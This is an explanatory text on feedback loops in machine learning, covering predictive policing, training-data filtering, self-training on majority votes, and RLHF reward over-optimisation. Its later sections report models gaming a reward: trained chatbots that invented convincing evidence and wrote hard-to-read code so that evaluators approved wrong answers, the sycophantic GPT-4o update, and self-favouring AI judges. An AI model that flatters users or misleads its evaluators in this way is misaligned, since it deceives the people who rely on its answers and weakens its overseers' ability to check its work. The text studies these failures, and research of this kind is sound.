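When the urn is evenly split, the chance is 47.6%, which is the right share for A. But once A's share of the balls has fallen to 40%, the chance is only 37.7%. The formula always gives A less than its current share, so that share keeps shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols, although it has only a tenth more crime.

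A's share of patrols can fall extremely slowly. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore random variation, A still gets about 41% of patrols after 1,000 recorded crimes, and its share falls to 10% only after more than 300 billion. The share falls much faster when the rates differ more or the system stops using old records, as real systems often do.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the area with the most recorded drug crime (609 incidents) with a randomly chosen area with only 7. Estimates from public health data suggested that the second area had nearly two thirds as much drug use as the first, so the first should have received 61% of patrols. The simulated system eventually sent every patrol to the first area.

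Once every patrol goes to one area, every discovered crime comes from there, as the system predicted. Anyone who checked the forecasts against the system's own records would therefore find nothing wrong.

Crime reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the police are. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and police discoveries equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. Their formula implies that the first area would then get about 66% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct 61% than the 100% it would get from discoveries alone.

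Their correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes, and to discard more of them from areas that get more patrols. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and A gets 90 of every 100 patrols. Officers discover about nine crimes in A and one in B. If the system discards each record from A with probability 90% and each record from B with probability 10%, an average of 0.9 records remain from each area, and the records now correctly show equal crime. In general, if p is A's share of patrols, new records arrive in the ratio

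p(1 − p) × A's crime rate : (1 − p)p × B's crime rate

The terms in p cancel, leaving only the crime rates. A less wasteful alternative is to keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol. Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson estimation.

In the simulations, the correction brought the urn close to the true crime rates. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police used, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The correction changes only the data that goes into the system, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code.

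The correction relies on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at its true rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is noisy and skewed by area, which might make their solutions fail. Every area must also have some chance of being patrolled, because weighting can't make up for missing records.

The same feedback loop can occur in content moderation. If a company sends reviewers only the posts that its classifier flags, and then retrains the classifier on their labels, the classifier learns little about the kinds of abuse it doesn't already flag. Recommender systems have a related problem, because people can click only on what the system shows them.

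### Filtering training text

Developers of language models also use classifiers to decide which web pages to train on. They take a collection they consider good, train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web text, and keep the pages that the classifier scores as most similar to the collection. A stricter filter always raises the average score of the remaining pages, but this does not show that they make better training material.

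Leo Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this by training models on text filtered to different degrees. The good collection was OpenWebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the raw material was Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web. The mildest filter discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text, so the stricter filters needed more raw material.

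As filtering became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. Results on several tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, with different turning points, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. GPT-3's developers had used a similar classifier to discard about 98.7% of their raw text, more than any filter in the experiment discarded. Gao's error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs of the same model.

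Gao speculates that the decline is a case of regressional Goodhart's law. This is not an obvious fit, because regressional failure in its ordinary form would make strict filtering less helpful than expected, but not harmful. His second experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that the classifier favoured text resembling pages shared on Reddit. He measured how much of the filtered text resembled books or abstracts of medical papers. The share of book-like text stayed flat until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply, and the share of medical text began to fall even earlier. If the classifier recognised quality in general, both shares should have risen as the filter became stricter. The classifier also scored each document separately, so its scores could not reflect a model's need for varied text.

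Later projects have found ways to filter less. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compared statistics of a better and a worse version of the same web data and based its filtering rules on the differences. One rule removed documents in which fewer than 12% of lines end in punctuation. With these rules, FineWeb outperformed C4, an older filtered dataset, while discarding a smaller share of the text.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether developers with enough computing power should filter at all. It compares models trained on an unfiltered pool of web text with models trained on filtered versions, the smallest of which keeps only 2.1% of the pool after removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier. As training used more computing power, the models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually beat all the others. One likely reason is that a long training run has to repeat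 a small dataset. That can't explain Gao's result, since all his models had the same amount of text. Strict filtering appears to have reduced variety in Gao's experiment and may have left too little text in the later one. A classifier that scores one document at a time can't detect either problem.

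## Training a model on its own majority votes

Developers can have a language model label its own training questions by asking it each question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. The model's repeated answers then serve as the annotations, and training the model on the resulting labels makes its answers agree with each other more often.

The method doesn't require anyone to find the true answers, and the majority answer is often right. Correct solutions to a maths problem all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. The correct answer can therefore win the vote easily even when the model is right only 40% of the time.

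Pseudo-labels are labels that a model generates and then learns from as if they were correct. The idea is older than chatbots. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) connects it to a 2013 technique in which classifiers learned from their own most confident labels. The known danger was confirmation bias, in which a classifier that trains on its own wrong label becomes more confident in the mistake and is likely to repeat it in the next round. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Arazo and others on this problem when discussing similar failures in language models.

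### One round of training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces answers and becomes more likely to produce the ones that are rewarded.

1. Draw 16 questions without their answers.
2. Have the current model write 32 solutions to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Take the most common final answer to each question as its pseudo-label.
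4. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. Adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that rewarded solutions become more likely.
6. Repeat with new questions and the adjusted model.

In step 5, the size of the adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the others. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 48 and 12 give 50. The method subtracts from each solution's reward the average reward of the other 31. A solution that ends in 48 therefore gets an adjusted reward of 1 − 19/31 = 0.39, and one that ends in 50 gets 0 − 20/31 = −0.65. If the true answer is 50, the update makes the model less likely to produce correct solutions. If all 32 solutions agree, each adjusted reward is 0 and the question has no effect on the model.

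The average reward is the share of solutions that agree with the majority. It doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the highest possible reward.

### From rapid gains to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on its own majority votes for three collections of problems. They trained a second copy on the true answers and tested both on separate competition problems. For two of the collections, the model trained on its own votes did about as well as the copy trained on true answers. At its best, it was roughly twice as accurate as before training.

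The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. At first, accuracy rose as quickly as it did in training on true answers. It peaked after 400–600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with 1, surrounded by meaningless text.

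This is the case of the earlier copying model in which everyone follows a cue unrelated to the question, so the trained model was right only on problems whose answer was 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the original model collapsed on an easier collection of problems after more than two passes through it.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several models on mathematics and science questions. Only the models with extra mathematical training improved when trained on their own majority votes. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A small Llama model improved only after the researchers trained it on worked examples of reasoning, and it improved more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens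 (word fragments) of mathematical text.

Extra mathematical training does not always seem to be essential. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), training on its own majority votes raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general model, from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. However, the model trained on the test questions, without their answers.

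### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A majority vote can return a wrong answer for two reasons. The model may give a wrong answer more often than the right one, or it may usually be right and have produced an unlucky sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers:

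U = B + (1 − 2B)V

U is the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong. B is 1 if the population majority, the answer that would win if the model voted an unlimited number of times, is wrong, and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the other answer wins in a limited sample of votes. When B is 0, the formula reduces to U = V. When B is 1, it becomes U = 1 − V, because the pseudo-label is then right only if the sample majority differs from the population majority.

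More votes shrink V quickly. If each solution is right with probability ρ and the model votes m times, then

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a two-answer question. Five votes elect the right answer only if at least three are right, which happens 31.7% of the time. V is therefore 31.7%, and the label is wrong 68.3% of the time. With 65 votes, V falls to 5.1% and the label is wrong 94.9% of the time. The extra votes have removed most of the sampling variation, but that variation was the only source of correct labels. (The bound is loose at these sizes. It allows V to be as high as 90% with five votes and 27% with 65.)

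| Questions | Wrong labels, 5 votes | Wrong labels, 65 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 60% of the time | 32% | 5% | 0% |
| Model right 40% of the time | 68% | 95% | 100% |
| Four fifths of the first kind, one fifth of the second | 39% | 23% | 20% |

In the mixed set, more votes improve the labels overall, but the error rate can't fall below 20%. It's also impossible to identify the bad questions from the votes, because with 65 votes, a typical split is about 39 to 26 whether the model is right 60% of the time or 40%.

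When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes. But if most of the wrong solutions make the same mistake, their shared answer can win instead.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority votes for the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Agreement rose to nearly 100%, which would have looked like steady progress to someone tracking only that measure. But almost every pseudo-label was wrong, and accuracy fell from only 0.8% to zero.

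Wang and colleagues also designed a method that makes more cautious updates when the votes are split. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but with this model on AIME 2025 it collapsed like the other three. The method reduces the harm from unlucky samples, but they accept that nobody can generally detect a wrong population majority without outside information.

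### Does training only sharpen existing answers?

He and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind can only sharpen the preferences a model starts with. Let p be the share of solutions that give the majority answer. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, and β sets how strong that penalty is. If training continued until it had fully optimised the reward for one round of votes, the new share would be

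p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a share of 60% grows to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If that answer is wrong and every other solution is right, accuracy falls from 40% to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that it reaches the same endpoint if the majority answer never changes and its share keeps growing.

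Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with any of five rewards that the model computed for itself raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. One reward was the majority vote, and the other four measured the model's confidence in its own text. Better settings delayed the fall, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Among the other models tested, only a Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning avoided collapse for its whole run.

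The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a solution. This favours short texts, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model began repeating itself. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training strengthened the answer the model already gave, right or wrong. Of the other three, the model's answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

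The theorem does not explain the collapse, though. If the majority answer to each question never changed, the model's final accuracy would equal that of the first majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single solution. But if a model answers 1 to everything, its majority answer must have changed on most questions. The theorem treats each question separately, whereas in practice the same parameters produce the answers to all of them.

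### How wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues start from the fact that all questions share the same parameters. Each question contributes a gradient, a small change for each parameter, and training adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch. They found that with 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little influence on the model's output for its own question, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

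A gradient has a length and a direction, like an arrow. The sum of 100 arrows of length 1 has a length of about 10 if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 if they all point the same way. Gradients from correct labels point partly the same way, because better reasoning on one problem helps with others, so their sum grows faster than the sum of gradients from unrelated errors.

To measure the harm, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the update that the true answers would have produced. Part of the difference only makes the update longer or shorter. The rest, which they call misdirection, is at right angles to the true update and turns it. If R is the length of this sideways part divided by the length of the true update, then

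R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εn − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ_g)

Here n is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. One question's sideways error has typical length s_e, and a true-answer gradient has typical length s_g. The average similarity in direction between two errors is ρ_e, and between two true-answer gradients it is ρ_g, where 0 means the directions are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

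Suppose 30% of the majority votes are wrong, errors and true gradients have the same length, and ρ_g is 0.02. Wilson and colleagues measured a value close to this ρ_g on one model's easier questions.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Misdirection if errors are as similar as true gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
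| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors average out in a large enough batch, however common they are, but errors that share a direction still misdirect the update by at least ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g). Here that is 0.30, which turns the update by about 17 degrees.

To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues took solutions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had written to 636 questions and reversed some of the true rewards. In one version they reversed rewards at random. In the other they took the reward away from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones. They estimated how closely the direction of the average update matched that of the true update, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite.

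| Rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are noise. The random estimate at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval, but the interval at 20% is 0.97 to 1.06. In theory, the result should be the same for any rate below one half. With 30% of rewards reversed at random, a correct solution earns 0.7 on average and an incorrect one 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the average update is 40% as long but points the same way. The length rule pushes the model towards shorter solutions on every question, and at 30% this outweighs the push towards correct ones.

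Real majority votes resembled the random errors. For five models with up to eight billion parameters, the estimated match with the true direction was between 1.00 and 1.01. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

These comparisons leave out questions on which the solutions were all right or all wrong, because the true answers give no gradient for them. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch. If all 16 solutions to a question are wrong, a majority vote still rewards one of the wrong answers. When Wilson and colleagues added the excluded questions back, misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The estimated match in average direction barely changed, at 0.985, though its margin of error was wider.

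In a related test, Rahman and colleagues replaced true answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, but a Llama model did worse on mathematics once half were wrong. So the tolerance for wrong labels that Wilson and colleagues describe may depend heavily on the model.

### Where the two accounts meet

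Wilson and colleagues found direct evidence that training can correct a wrong majority. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard problems that were not among its training questions, apart from one exact duplicate and two close matches. Before training, the majority answer among 64 solutions was wrong on 66 of the problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training that only strengthened the existing answer to each question would not produce these corrections.

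He and colleagues found something similar. They trained a model on each of six problems separately, all ones where its most rewarded solution was usually wrong, and each time it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. In another test, they trained it on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them, and it still improved on two competitions.

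Most of the improvement Wilson and colleagues measured is what sharpening would produce. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a single solution rose by 24 percentage points, while that of a 64-vote majority rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, so single solutions had mostly caught up with the vote. Training on true answers raised the majority's accuracy to 84.5%. The two methods therefore lead to different majority accuracy, even though their updates nearly match at each step. In an earlier comparison at step 10, larger batches did not close the gap.

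One reason may be that errors build up between steps. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors at each step had pointed in unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues therefore describe their result as local. They trained only one model, for 26 steps.

Those 26 steps covered about 6,700 questions, at 256 per step. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, so their model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 questions when its accuracy peaked. The models differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before the stage at which collapse usually begins. Their formula suggests how collapse could happen. A tendency to answer 1 is the same error on every question, so it would not cancel out. Neither group ran the obvious test, which is to measure whether errors become more alike just before a collapse.

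### Stopping in time

The simplest protection is a small set of questions with trusted answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same step, so the model kept nearly all its gains. A set this small can't locate the peak exactly, but it makes a collapse obvious. On DAPO, the gains were still only three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved.

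Developers may also be able to detect falling accuracy without knowing the correct answers. When accuracy began to fall, the reward jumped and the model's output probabilities suddenly moved much further from those of the original model. A slow decline might not cause either change.

Another option is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and use those labels throughout training. The model then can't earn more reward by changing the labels. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, this made training more stable and about as effective. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model provided only 63% of the push in the true direction, compared with 98% for fresh votes. Slower learning may be acceptable in exchange for stability, but neither experiment establishes how much learning slows over a long run.

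Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. In one version, they chose these problems by how strongly the original model's votes agreed. The model did not collapse during three passes, and its accuracy was close to that achieved by training on the whole collection with true answers. Agreement was useful here because the researchers measured it before training began to raise it. They warn that a longer run could still collapse.

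Training on a small collection of problems can also help. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. Consistent with this, the outputs of the model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from the original as those of the model trained on 512. But the collapse Wang and colleagues observed happened on just 30 problems, so a small collection doesn't guarantee stability, at least for a model that starts with almost no correct answers.

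He et al. propose using how long a model lasts before collapsing to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more, and the test took less than a fifth of the computing needed to train on true answers. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%, and checking that accuracy requires true answers.

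### Checking answers by running code

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In Liao and colleagues' system, a second model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets several votes instead of one.

Suppose 36 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and 28 give the right one, so a plain vote picks the wrong answer. The checker approves 14 of the right solutions and, by mistake, 6 of the wrong ones. If each approved solution gets five votes and every other solution gets one, the right answer receives 14 + 14 × 5 = 84 votes and the wrong one 30 + 6 × 5 = 60. The checker makes many mistakes, but it changes the outcome because it approves right solutions more often than wrong ones.

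Across five models and three mathematics tests, this method beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH-500. When that model had to write its own checking programs, it reached only 16.7% on AIME 2024, a gain too small to distinguish from noise. Two other models did almost as well with their own programs as with a separate checker's.

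The clearest result came from logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A model that initially scored 52.1% fell to 48.6% after training on its own majority votes, but rose to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the solutions instead.

The checks can also add errors. The usual checker judged only about three quarters of solutions correctly, so giving approved solutions extra votes worked better than ignoring every unapproved one. With a very weak checker, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting.

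He and colleagues tried a simpler check, in which a model judged its own solutions to puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. These puzzles are hard to solve, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The accuracy of the model's judgements dipped after about 200 training steps and then recovered, while its true success rate kept rising. The model still produces its own reward, but if it does the arithmetic properly, it can't earn that reward just by repeating an answer. One base model succeeded with only one of two versions of the checking instructions.

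Programs can check arithmetic, logic and some computer code, but not whether a comment is abusive or which of two answers people would prefer. If a model learned from its own votes on such questions, detecting a wrong majority would still require trusted human judgements.

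## Training a model to win its evaluators' approval

When no program can check an answer, developers can ask people to judge it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score.
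3. Training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

In step 2, developers usually assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer the higher one:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points 95%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score the reward model gives it, which is what training raises.

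The reward model usually stays frozen during training, so the same answer always gets the same score. The model being trained can find answers that the reward model scores too highly, but people who later read a bad answer can still reject it. Fresh human ratings are less stable because they depend on how the trained model writes. If training makes the model's mistakes harder to notice, the raters become less accurate, and another round of ratings won't reveal the problem.

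### Pushing against a frozen reward model

Measuring how far a reward model drifts from human opinion would take a huge number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* instead used a large "gold" reward model, with six billion parameters, in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then optimise against a small model and check the gold model's score at any point.

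They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

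best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers.

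| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who could see only that score would choose from as many answers as the budget allowed.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Independent, normally distributed errors can't fully explain why true reward falls, because they would slow its rise but never reverse it.

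The experiments also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further for the same gain. Penalizing KL divergence, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the trade-off. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns, however, that this result may depend on the training settings.

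### What later work changed

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the truth.

The rise and fall is only one possible pattern. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain conditions true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their method for finding the turning point needs true scores for some answers, since the proxy score looks equally good in all four cases.

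*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a proxy reward based on surface features of the text. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero, without even an early gain, and the answers grew until they reached the length limit. The proxy probably contained too little information about correctness for even gentle optimisation to help.

The 2022 experiments found that more preference data helped but did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

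gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is small, the chatbot can't use what the data contains, and if M is small, raising K further doesn't increase true reward.

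To test how the gain depends on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since √log M increases by only 40% across that 500-fold range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

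The rule also suggests how hard to optimise. K should grow with log M. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. But these experiments, like those of 2022, used a model in place of human raters, so they cannot show what happens when the raters also become less accurate.

### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

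Wen and colleagues tested that possibility with real evaluators. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct decisions. They did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

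The reading models were trained against one of two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests. In all three setups, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

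| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the specialised reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

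The evaluators were making an effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

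In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each story to a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can get more reward only by making its answers sound correct.

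Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, used a newer chatbot and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they went back to showing only part of the story, accuracy stayed close to guessing. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not, so the choice of chatbot or the step-by-step reasoning also mattered. They had too little computing power to find out which, and they did not repeat the human study.

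*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many companies shorten texts in this way, and says it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is a fair reason to limit the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot should have to answer questions about a story it could not read.

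The finding that real evaluators approved more wrong answers from these models still stands, but it no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the chatbot is able to learn the right answer. The programming result is less affected because only about a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the limit, but nobody in this exchange has repeated the experiment with the full text.

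### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has already led deployed systems to mislead people. OpenAI described a related failure in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

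OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked useful when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

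Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

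The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the new training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it gives better advice. The expert testers gave the only unfavorable assessment OpenAI describes, without a score to compare with the other results.

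OpenAI has not published how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. The clicks are therefore a likely but unproven cause. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

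### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Users choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Wen and colleagues point out that these votes often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on each comparison, so a model can rise in the rankings by being persuasive.

Developers can also gain by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the best, with Meta testing 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and the error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top version would score about 20 points too high on average. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that their testing policy was public and that fresh votes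 after release correct this kind of error. Fresh votes do correct random error, but if the company picked the version whose style voters like best, that advantage will persist in later votes.

### Why developers use AI judges

Human votes are slow and expensive, so many developers use AI judges instead. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 judgements from eight models to study how they assess medical answers. A review by physicians was still incomplete when the paper appeared. AI judges also tend to agree well with people. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) describe them as highly accurate at approximating human annotators on various tasks.

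An AI judge can agree with people on most questions and still be biased towards one model. Suppose people compare models A and B on 1,000 questions and prefer each 500 times, and the judge agrees with them on 900 questions, or 90%. If the judge picks each model in 50 of the 100 disagreements, the result is still a tie. If it picks A in all 100, A wins 600 to 400.

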